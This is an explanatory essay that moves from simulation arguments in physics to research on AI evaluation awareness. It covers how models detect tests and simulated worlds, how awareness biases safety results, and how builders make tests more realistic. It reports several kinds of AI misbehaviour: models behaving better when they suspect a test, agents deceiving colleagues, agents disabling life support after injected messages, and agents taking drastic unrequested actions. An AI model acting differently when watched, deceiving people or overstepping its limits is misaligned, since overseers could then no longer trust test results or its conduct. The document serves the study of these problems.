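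The argument goes wrong when it moves from what a theory can prove to what a computer can run. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) illustrates the difference with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. In each generation, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. But anyone can work out each generation from the one before, because applying the rules doesn't require knowing whether the pattern will settle down.

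To save the argument, Faizal and colleagues would need to show that the universe's evolution from one moment to the next requires solving an undecidable problem. This would be hypercomputation, which no Turing machine can perform. Redden says that nobody has shown a physical system capable of it. His reason is the Church-Turing thesis, but this is circular, because the dispute is about whether that thesis holds for our universe. The burden of proof is still on Faizal and colleagues, since they claim to have proved an impossibility, and their statement that T(x) exists in nature assumes what they need to show.

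They support this statement with undecidable problems from physics. No single algorithm can decide whether any given material has a gap between its lowest energy and the next, or whether any given system of many particles will reach thermal equilibrium. The proofs apply to idealised systems of unlimited size, whereas laboratory samples are finite. Wolpert notes that these properties don't conflict with the physical Church-Turing thesis, because experiments can't measure them.

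Faizal and colleagues also appeal to the principle that every fact must have an adequate explanation. They reason that if no algorithm can derive a fact, its explanation must be non-algorithmic. The Game of Life is again a counterexample. If a pattern never settles down, the rules and the starting pattern fully explain why, even if nobody can prove that it never does.

Two further steps are weak. The paper presents Chaitin's theorem as showing that every sufficiently complex statement is undecidable, but some complex statements are trivial to prove. For example, if N is a random number with a million digits, the statement that N equals N is about as complex as N. The paper also relies on an argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no algorithm can prove. But people can be sure that a formal system's unprovable Gödel statement is true only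 if they know that the system is consistent, and a computer given the same assumption can derive the statement too.

Even if nature did perform hypercomputation, we might still be in a simulation. The simulators might have hypercomputers, a case that Wolpert excludes. They might also use ordinary computers and give us only approximate results. People make a finite number of observations, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. If physicists found a box that correctly answered a million difficult questions about whether programs halt, that would be surprising and would be evidence against most ordinary computers as our substrate, but the box could still be reading from a stored table of answers.

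### What a reasoner cannot know about itself

In 1995 Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change.

In a toy example, the world consists of a lamp and Emmy, whose entire memory is one switch. The lamp and the switch can each be on or off, so the world has four possible states. Emmy looks at the lamp and sets her switch to match it. If the switch is on, she can correctly infer that the lamp is on too, so she knows the complete state of her world.

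Then the lamp goes out. Her memory is still on and still means that both are on, so she is wrong. She could use a different code, in which "on" means that her memory is on and the lamp is off, but then she couldn't recognise the state in which both are on. Whatever code she chooses, her two memory settings can identify at most two of the four states. A second memory switch would let her identify four states, but the world would then have eight.

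Breuer's limit applies only to the present. An observer whose memory can grow may later hold a complete record of an earlier state, as a self-simulating computer does when it halts.

Wolpert had already found limits that don't depend on memory size. In 2008 he defined an inference device as anything one can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, such as a computer, a measuring instrument or a person. No inference device can answer every question about itself correctly. If someone asks it whether its answer to that question will be "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong.

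If two devices can be set up independently, they also can't both infer all of each other's answers. Suppose device A has to give the same answer as device B, while B has to give the opposite answer to A. At least one of them must fail, however powerful they are. So if a simulator's computer could infer all of Emmy's answers, and the two could be set up independently, Emmy could not infer all of the computer's answers.

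Emmy would face these limits in an unsimulated world too, so encountering them would not be evidence of a simulation. They also don't prevent her from learning a lot about other things, including whether her world has a grid.

### Different computers, same history

Any test Emmy performs is part of her world's history, since her substrate produces the equipment, the result and her memory of it. If two substrates produce the same internal history, or both assign the same probability to each possible history, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and no internal test can distinguish them. This applies to a faithful simulation and an unsimulated world, and to an encrypted simulation and an unencrypted one with the same history. Wolpert points out that people who were simulating themselves also could not discover whether they were the ones running the computer or the ones inside it.

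But two substrates that have produced the same history so far may differ later. A continuous universe and one on a very fine grid could agree on every observation made so far, yet differ in the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays that physicists record next year. Until then, nobody inside could tell which one they lived in, but only because they had not yet made the right observation, which no theorem about computation would prevent them from making.

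## 2023 to 2026: AI systems that recognise tests and simulated worlds

AI systems often work in worlds that people have built, so the builders can check what a system infers about its world. Nobody could check a physicist's conclusion that a computer runs our universe. Most of these AI systems are language models, which take in text and produce text. A language model becomes an agent when people connect it to tools, which are programs that let it act, for example by sending a message or switching on a pump. It learns about its surroundings from the text that the tools return.

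*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example of a model suspecting that it was being tested. During a retrieval test in 2024, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus speculated that someone had inserted a passage "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

### Tests, simulated worlds and hardware

That remark is a sign of evaluation awareness, because the model suspected a test. Simulation awareness is an AI system's recognition that its surroundings are constructed, whether or not it thinks anyone is testing it. A system can have either without the other. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers. But it was searching the real web, so there was no simulated world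 to recognise.

An engineer might place an agent in a simulated factory to plan repairs, not to test the agent. The agent could correctly recognise that the factory was simulated but would be wrong to infer that it was being tested.

Neither kind of awareness involves knowing about hardware. The model and its simulated surroundings are usually separate programs, often on separate machines, so a model cannot learn about the chips it runs on from a fault in the surroundings, such as a badly simulated factory. It may know which chips its makers use, but from background reading. Researchers have concentrated on measuring the two kinds of awareness rather than knowledge of hardware.

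### Early measurements

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues called a model situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether people are testing it or using it for real work. In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers seven components of this ability. In one, models classify short excerpts of text as coming from a test or from real use.

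Joe Needham and colleagues measured that one component on a larger scale in 2025. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits them with introducing the term "evaluation awareness". They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

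Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models and material. Of their 746 transcripts, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

These scores don't depend on how common tests are, but a model's chance of being right when it flags a conversation as a test does. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.8. A flag then multiplies the odds that a conversation is a test by 4. If tests and real conversations are equally common, a flagged conversation has an 80% chance of being a test. If only one conversation in a thousand is a test, as could be the case in everyday use, the chance is 0.4%, so nearly every flag would be wrong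 despite the model's good score.

### Asking, reading and probing

Needham's group and Li's both measured awareness by asking the model directly. This works with any model that accepts text, but the question itself raises the possibility of a test. AUROC partly corrects for this. If the question raises every transcript's test-likeness rating by the same amount, the order of the ratings doesn't change, so neither does the score. The correction fails if the question affects ratings of ambiguous transcripts more than clear ones. The model might also answer dishonestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has yet tested in this setting.

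How much test awareness researchers find in a model can depend heavily on how they word the question. For two collections of test tasks, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind each conversation, and it chose measuring an AI system's performance as the motive at most 5% of the time. When they asked where the same conversations had come from, it chose a test more than 89% of the time. These answers need not conflict, since people often build tests from realistic work.

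Models also react to features of a transcript that have nothing to do with testing, such as the style of the model that wrote the replies. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge conversations from real use, in which different models had written the replies. All six judges rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. About 11% of the variation in ratings depended on which model had written the replies.

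Researchers can instead read the reasoning that many models write before they act, to see whether a model raises the possibility of a test without being asked. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. Anthropic saw such remarks rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This method gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of them.

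The remaining method is to examine the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading text and producing it. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that predicts from these numbers whether the text comes from a test. Such probes work on several models, and when researchers altered the relevant numbers, the models' behaviour changed. Outsiders usually can't use this method on the most capable models because it requires access to their internals.

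Anthropic used a version of this method for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for interpreting the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from a set of behavioural tests, and an AI judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

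The 43% excludes any transcript in which the model recognised the test but acted as it would have anyway. It is not comparable to the earlier figure of about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's documentation, the 29% covers transcripts in which the model privately considered that someone might be testing it, which is a looser condition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

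### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

cheema complains that Anthropic's figures don't show whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. The task gave the model an easy way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

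peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It also tests what the model does when someone tells it about a test, which is different from noticing one. But if Fable 5.2 reacts in the same way to a test it has recognised for itself, the test will make it look more honest than it is in ordinary use.

Other results suggest a weaker effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models that say they are in a test behave much like models that don't. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside organisation declined to judge one leading model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The model had remarked on being tested so often that the organisation considered its own results unreliable.

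### The Trilemma study: an office that agents may not believe in

Most of these measurements treat awareness as a yes-or-no question about tests. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) instead sorts agents' remarks by topic. In its simulated company, each employee has an AI agent that handles messages and calendars. A manager's agent oversees four other agents as they divide two tasks among their employees. Alice and Carol have each told friends in confidence that they won't work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to. Their agents have instructions to keep such confidences, while the agent of another employee, Dan, has instructions to press for reasons.

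The study is mainly about whether agents in this position mislead their colleagues, and most of Alice's and Carol's agents did. The agents also wrote private reasoning, some of which commented on the world around them. The researchers analysed this reasoning for 350 agents, using seven models with ten runs per model and five agents per run.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the remarks in three stages. It first picked out 140 agents whose reasoning seemed to treat their world as constructed. It then listed 3,768 sentences from those agents that might do so, and finally reread each one in context to check whether it did. It found 1,417 that did. Most of the rest were accurate descriptions of life in the company. For example, every employee there has an AI assistant, so an agent that wrote that Dan's messages came from Dan's assistant was correct.

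The sentences fell into four main categories:

- The purpose of the scenario, such as what a test might want the agent to do.
- The nature of the situation, such as a plain statement that it is a simulation.
- The reality of the people and the world, such as a suspicion that someone wrote a reply in advance.
- The way the environment runs, such as how its clock moves.

Agents that treated the situation, the people or the data as made up received the label "suspects-eval". Agents that noticed only how the environment ran received the label "simulation-aware". There were 90 agents in the "suspects-eval" group (26%) and 38 in the "simulation-aware" group (11%). The other 222 gave no sign of awareness in their reasoning. The rates varied enormously between models:

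| Model (50 agents each) | Suspects-eval | Simulation-aware |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 18% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 8% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 4% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 2% | 6% |

The labels don't correspond exactly to evaluation awareness and simulation awareness as defined above. The "suspects-eval" group could include an agent that thought its colleagues were fictional but never mentioned a test. Six of the nine Qwen agents in that group qualified only because they blamed an odd message or timestamp on the simulation. Of the 90 agents in the group, 73 reasoned about what the scenario was for, which is closer to suspicion of a test. If simulation awareness includes every agent that treated any part of the world as constructed, the total is 128 agents, or 37%.

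The "simulation-aware" group may also be too large. About 85% of its remarks concern a clock that moves forward whenever the agent uses a tool. One GLM agent calculated that each check for messages took about five seconds, so four minutes would take 48 checks. But Taraz and colleagues ran the clock continuously at twice normal speed. An agent that sees the clock only when it uses a tool can't tell whether it moves continuously or only at those moments. An agent in a real office could make the same kind of calculation without believing that anything was simulated.

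All seven models faced the same situation, so the differences in their responses must come from the models. A DeepSeek agent might start with higher prior odds that any task is a test, or treat the same oddity as stronger evidence. It might also be more likely to write down its suspicions. The study can't separate these explanations because it counts only what agents wrote.

Suspecting an evaluation made little difference to the agents' honesty. Among Alice's and Carol's agents, 34 of the 41 suspicious agents misled their colleagues (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no awareness (74%). Much of this gap arises because 31 of the 41 were DeepSeek agents, which misled people at a high rate whether or not they were suspicious. Taraz and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

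### The crewed habitat: repairing a world after agents notice its faults

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) describes repairing a simulated world as agents found fault with it, whereas the office study used only one version of its world. Habdank's agents ran the life-support systems of a lunar habitat with four crew members. He based the habitat on BioSim, a simulator that began at NASA. An agent worked up to 24 shifts, four simulated hours apart. In each shift, it read the state of the air, water and equipment, adjusted the controls and wrote a report. The main experiment tested whether malicious messages, which began in the seventh shift, could turn the agent against the crew.

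Habdank worried that an agent might let the crew die because it didn't believe they existed. In early trials, agents concluded from several kinds of clues that they were in a simulation.

Some clues showed that the habitat had no past. On the first shift every piece of equipment read zero, because the simulated plant had never run, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Sensor timestamps also counted up from zero. Habdank then gave the timestamps ordinary calendar dates and ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before each agent took over.

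Other clues were mistakes in how the habitat worked. Consecutive readings had identical timestamps, so he made the clock advance slightly whenever the agent used a tool. Crew members briefly vanished from their compartments, and the units on displays sometimes disagreed with those on the controls. Some air or water flows were the wrong size when he shortened the simulation's time step. A physicist would recognise this last fault as an artefact because the result depended on the step size, but the agent saw only one step size and so could not have compared results.

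Other clues came from how the test was built. Agents treated placeholder names for the crew as evidence of a test, so Habdank replaced them with the names of living astronauts. One agent recognised the simulator, BioSim, from its sensor names and reporting style. Another read files outside its workspace and found the malicious message labelled as test material. Habdank then disguised BioSim's conventions and blocked access to the files.

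After these repairs, Habdank searched the agents' reports for "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated". Across 672 episodes, the words appeared in three reports, all written after the malicious messages began. None of the three agents claimed to be in a simulation. One repeated a statement from the messages, and another cited the physical consistency of the plant as a reason not to believe the messages.

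### Why silence in the reports proves little

Some of the models also produced a trace of their reasoning, and there the same kind of search gave a very different result. These figures cover only the first six shifts, before any malicious message arrived:

| Model | Episodes with a reasoning trace | Traces with a simulation word |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 72 of 72 | 54 (75%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74 of 74 | 25 (34%) |
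| GPT-6 Sol | 69 of 69 | 14 (20%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 140 of 165 | 11 (8%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 of 33 | 1 (3%) |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 218 | unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 41 | unknown |

At this stage, 105 of the 388 episodes with a trace contained a simulation word, but none of the agents' reports did. If the agents in those 105 episodes recognised the simulation, they all left it out of their reports, as an unaware agent would. A report that didn't mention the simulation was therefore about equally probable with or without awareness, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

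An agent has ordinary reasons to leave such a suspicion out of its report, which is supposed to describe the habitat. A doubt about whether the habitat exists doesn't help anyone run it. Before the repairs, agents could point to something concrete, such as equipment that read zero, which belongs in a report even if the plant is real. Afterwards, they may have had only a general suspicion. The repairs clearly changed what agents reported. But because Habdank judged the repairs by those reports, he can't tell how much they changed what agents recognised.

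The traces are also incomplete evidence. Of the 672 episodes, 284 had no trace, and some traces may be summaries of longer reasoning. A word search misses an agent that writes "this looks like an exercise" and counts one that mentions a simulation without thinking it is in one. The office study's three stages of judging catch more of these errors. Neither method can detect an agent that recognises a simulation but writes nothing about it. That would require examining the agent's internal activity.

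Grok 4.7 usually mentioned a simulation in its first shift, while surveying the plant. It wrote more than twice as much reasoning as Grok 4.6 and used simulation words about ten times as often in the same amount of text. Habdank ran it at its highest reasoning setting, so the difference may not come entirely from the new version.

Agents that mentioned a simulation did not behave consistently. In six Grok 4.7 episodes, the instructions told the agent to trust the source of the malicious messages. Five of these agents had mentioned a simulation, and all six switched off life support. In another six episodes, the same messages came from a source the agent had no duty to obey. Five agents had again mentioned a simulation, but none of the six switched off life support.

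### An agent with one foot outside

Emmy's mind runs on the same computer as her world, so she can't detect changes in that computer's speed. A language model in a simulated habitat, however, reasons in a separate program from the one that computes the habitat's air and pumps. If the habitat's clock stops while the model keeps working, the model can detect this by reading the clock twice. In this respect the model is more like Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, although it can't look away from the simulation as he can.

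The model's training data also describes real pumps, offices and clocks, whereas physicists have nothing outside our universe to compare it with. AI agents therefore have a much better chance than we do of detecting a constructed world, even when both use the same kinds of clue.

### Five kinds of clue

Agents have used artefacts in practice to recognise simulated worlds. The frozen clock in the habitat came from the way the program handled time, much as uneven particle energies would come from a spacetime grid. The agent that named BioSim identified the particular program, which no proposed physics experiment could do. A cubic pattern in cosmic rays, for example, would suggest only a method of computing. The agent could name BioSim because the program is public and descriptions of it were probably in the agent's training data.

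Fixing one artefact can create another. Habdank's remedy for the frozen clock was to move it forward each time the agent used a tool. The GLM agents in the office study said their own clock moved this way, and the judge counted that as a sign that they had recognised a simulation.

**Resource limits.** An agent might notice that its world is too small or too slow, as a program can in a virtual machine. For example, it might find that every document in a supposedly large company concerns the same four people. The corresponding proposals in physics are to overload the simulator or give it a problem that has no shortcut. The idea remains hypothetical for AI agents, since neither the office study nor the habitat study reports that an agent inferred a simulation from a shortage of memory or computing power. Such a shortage would also be weak evidence, because companies routinely limit the memory,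 time and network access of agents that do real work.

**Internal inconsistency.** Vanishing crew members and mismatched units are small-scale versions of Barrow's glitches, in which the laws of nature briefly seem to fail. Agents have noticed such faults, but they are also common in real workplaces, where sensors break and software attaches the wrong name to a message. The probability of an inconsistency in an unsimulated office, P(E|¬S), is therefore high. A confirmed breakdown of a basic physical law would be much more surprising, and so potentially much stronger evidence of a simulation. A fault that real equipment could not produce, such as a person disappearing from a sealed room, is also strong evidence if the agent can rule out a faulty sensor.

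Consistency can also persuade an agent that its world is real, as it did the agent that trusted the habitat because its physics made sense. That inference was mistaken, because a good simulator also produces consistent physics and consistency can rule out only poor ones.

The habitat's unused equipment is a clear observed case of missing history, suspicious because a plant with a crew already living in it should have been running for some time. The beginning of our universe gives no similar reason for suspicion. Cosmologists trace its history back about 13.8 billion years, and we have no outside record showing that it should be older. A simulator could also start a world partway through with a complete set of false records, as in Bertrand Russell's example of a world that began five minutes ago.

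Builders rarely go that far for AI agents. Habdank's 24 hours of preparation gave the equipment plausible readings, but a real habitat would also have months of maintenance notes and old arguments about them. An agent could treat their absence as evidence that the habitat is simulated, although a real employer might not have shared them. The agent's lack of memories isn't evidence, because a language model usually starts a real job without any memory of earlier ones.

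Agents have used their knowledge of how people write tests as a clue since Claude 3 Opus's remark in 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a particular test while searching the web, and many of the DeepSeek agents in the office asked themselves what a test would require them to do. Models learn about tests from published papers, example questions and discussions. The closest parallel in physics is Bostrom's argument, which also relies on what the builders of simulated worlds are likely to do. But Bostrom has to guess at the habits of civilisations that nobody has observed, while a language model may have read the work of the people testing it.

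This knowledge can make an agent suspicious even if the world contains no technical faults. Nobody lives on the Moon, so an agent solely responsible for four astronauts there has good reason to suspect a simulation, even if the pumps behave realistically. That may explain why Grok 4.7 mentioned a simulation so early and so often after Habdank had repaired the faults. An office dispute over two tasks is much more ordinary, but two neatly conflicting instructions might still look like a deliberate test.

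The same knowledge can lead an agent to mistake the real world for a simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of a model's training tasks took place in constructed worlds, and that it starts each new task assuming the same odds. It then sees something ten times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The odds of a simulation fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, which is still a probability of about 91%. Taraz and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents made this kind of mistake, repeatedly reasoning that they might be in a simulation and explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, dealing with real people.

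## Building environments for agents that may notice

Anyone building a simulated world for an AI agent has to allow for the possibility that the agent will recognise it as simulated. The builder can make the world more realistic, assemble it from records of real work, tell the agent openly that it is simulated, train the agent to behave the same way whether the world is simulated or real, or measure how often the agent notices and correct the results. None of these works well enough alone, so a builder will probably need several.

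### How awareness biases a test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes as real and 1% of the runs it takes as tests. The builder wants to know the first figure, because it predicts what the agent will do at work. If the agent recognises a share a of the test runs, the builder instead measures:

measured rate = a × 1% + (1 − a) × 10%

The measured rate of misbehaviour is 6.4% if the agent recognises 40% of the runs as tests and 1.9% if it recognises 90%. A new version whose only change was this improvement in recognising tests would therefore seem to misbehave less than a third as often.

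*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests that range from chat to controlling a robot, found a gap of this kind. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. With that gap, an agent that recognised a fifth of its tests would lower its measured rate only from 39% to 36%, so the bias matters most when agents recognise most of their tests. The comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful, since an obviously dangerous task could cause both the suspicion and the caution. Suspicion doesn't always lead to caution, either. In one episode, a model considered refusing but went ahead with a pour because it guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done".

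Awareness can also make an agent look worse than it is, because an agent that believes no real person can get hurt may take risks it would avoid in real work. Suppose the two rates above were swapped, so that the agent misbehaved in 10% of the runs it recognised and 1% of the others. The true rate would be 1%, but the builder would measure 4.6% if the agent recognised 40% of the runs and 9.1% if it recognised 90%. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore counts recognising a simulation, which may raise the measured rate of misconduct, separately from recognising a test of conduct, which may lower it. The models in that investigation often called the same services real at one point in a run and simulated at another, so treating each run as either recognised or not is a simplification.

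### Raising fidelity

Many tests of conduct use Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, simulates the tested agent's environment, including the users' messages and the results of tool calls. To measure how realistic the simulation is, researchers show a judge, usually another model, one record of a test and one of real use, and ask which is real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test, so random guessing would give a win rate of about 50%.

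Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor a library of real instructions, tool definitions and software projects to copy from. In 50 tests that tempted a coding agent to cheat, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often the agent cheated. The library helped much less in a scenario where the agent learned that it would soon be shut down and could try to prevent it. There the win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario in more detail, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the library then raised it to 19.3%.

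*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by a poor environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Better materials can reduce only the first kind. Souly and colleagues point out that an agent would be just as suspicious if the same task came up in real work, so suspicion caused by the task needn't make a test unrepresentative. This is a good defence of tests built on rare but real tasks, but it doesn't apply to tasks that no real user would set.

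One can also spend more computing power on each of the auditor's moves. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the auditor draft four versions of every move. A copy of the tested model criticised each draft twice, and the auditor revised it each time. The copy then chose the version that looked most like real use. Across 149 scenarios, the win rate rose on all four models:

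| Tested model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

They also ran coding agents inside the software that customers actually use, such as Claude Code. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%.

The extra realism changed the test results. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the auditor bluntly asked for something harmful, but it often went along when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in the original tests mainly because it took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It rarely did this in the realistic versions, so its score improved.

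Making the tests more realistic also moved them away from their purpose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for how closely GPT-5.5's tests followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Looking for the cause, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 considered the test's purpose in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The method also gives a copy of the tested model some control over the test, which a dishonest model could abuse, though they saw no sign of this.

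### Why long tasks are harder to disguise

A builder who removes every obvious fault may still leave many slight ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each thing the agent observes is 1.05 times as probable in the simulation as in the real world. One such observation is almost worthless as evidence. If the observations are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so 100 of them change the odds by a factor of:

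1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131

An agent that began with a 1% credence that its world was simulated would end with about 57% after 100 independent observations, each favoring simulation by a likelihood ratio of 1.05. If the builder improved the simulation until each ratio was 1.025, 100 observations would multiply the odds by about 12, but 200 would multiply them by about 140. Halving the strength of every clue therefore only doubles the length of task the builder can disguise.

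The figures apply to an agent that notices every clue, weighs it correctly and keeps a running total. They also require the clues to be independent, which they often are not. If the same model writes all the emails in a simulated office, a phrase it overuses counts as one clue, however many emails contain it.

Some of the evidence fits this picture. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that a tool for writing realistic opening messages made the openings more convincing, but not the whole records. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent their extra computing power on longer tests, the records were three to five times as long, and judges found them less realistic than those from the drafting method. *SayDo* points the other way. Its models voiced suspicion of a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes but only 6% of those in which they controlled a robot over many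 steps. A single hazardous request can look like a test, and a busy agent may have less reason to write about its doubts. An agent doesn't necessarily use the extra evidence that a long task gives it.

### Building from records of real work

A builder can avoid inventing most of the clues by starting from real events. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, dated August 2025 to March 2026, from users who had allowed such use, and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Everything the model read before replying was therefore real, apart from the removed details.

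GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, along with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for rebuilt conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

The method can also predict how often a new model will misbehave, and the developers can check the prediction after release. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better overall than assuming the same rates as the previous model. Its worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and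 the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the rebuilt setting and the real one.

Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because a new agent may run a command that is not in the original record. Letting an untested agent act on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model invent the missing results, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI staff. When that model had little information, its invented results had a win rate of 11.6%. The rate rose to 49.5% when it could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only versions of network services.

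Records of real work have limits that better engineering won't remove. They contain only situations that have already arisen, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The records also belong to the companies that run the models. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but predictions based on it are less accurate. OpenAI found that 95% of these predictions came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

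### What a judge's failure shows

To audit an environment, a builder can collect records of real work, run the same tasks in the simulation, and ask a judge to tell the real record from the simulated one in each unlabeled pair. The judge should see each pair in both orders. It also helps to include pairs in which both records are real, to learn what the judge finds suspicious for reasons unrelated to the simulation. If the judge does better than chance, the builder can use its explanations to decide what to repair.

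Menon's *Measuring eval awareness* shows that how realistic a simulation appears depends on which model judges it and how the model is asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 compared the same ten simulated records with the same ten real ones. Sonnet 4.5 mistook the simulated record for the real one in 28% to 45% of pairs, depending on the scenario, while Opus 4.5 did so in only 4% to 7%. Sonnet 4.5 was also swayed by order, with win rates 30 to 43 percentage points higher when the simulated record came second. When the models rated the records one at a time, both gave every simulated record a lower average score than every real one, so even Sonnet 4.5 separated the two groups perfectly.

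A judge's success proves that the records differ, but a failure shows only that this judge, given this question, did not find a difference. The records may still contain information that a reader with more knowledge or computing power could detect, just as a simulated person's mind might contain evidence of the simulation that the person could never extract. Souly and colleagues found that the best of their judges identified simulated versions of ordinary coding tasks only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. That result was encouraging for those models, but it is weak evidence about the models of a year later.

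The same caution applies to the 49.5% that Williams and colleagues reached. Their judge was based on GPT-5.4, while the agent in the simulation was the newer GPT-5.5. They tried to strengthen the judge as they improved the simulation, but a judge reads a finished record, while an agent can investigate by opening a file the builder never expected anyone to open, or by asking the same question twice and comparing the answers.

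### Correcting the results

If raising fidelity fails, the builder might estimate how often the agent notices and adjust for it. In the earlier example, the agent recognises 90% of its tests. Over 1,000 runs, it would misbehave in 9 of the 900 it recognises and in 10 of the other 100. A builder who knew which runs the agent had recognised could exclude them and recover the true rate of 10%. But with only 100 runs left, a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18% would be consistent with the data.

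In practice the builder doesn't know which runs the agent recognised as tests. Suppose the agent mentions a test in only half of the runs it recognised. The builder then sets aside 450 runs and keeps 550, including 450 that the agent recognised without mentioning it. On average these 550 runs contain 14.5 cases of misbehaviour, so the "corrected" rate is 2.6%. This is hardly better than the uncorrected 1.9%, and it is more misleading because the builder believes the problem has been dealt with.

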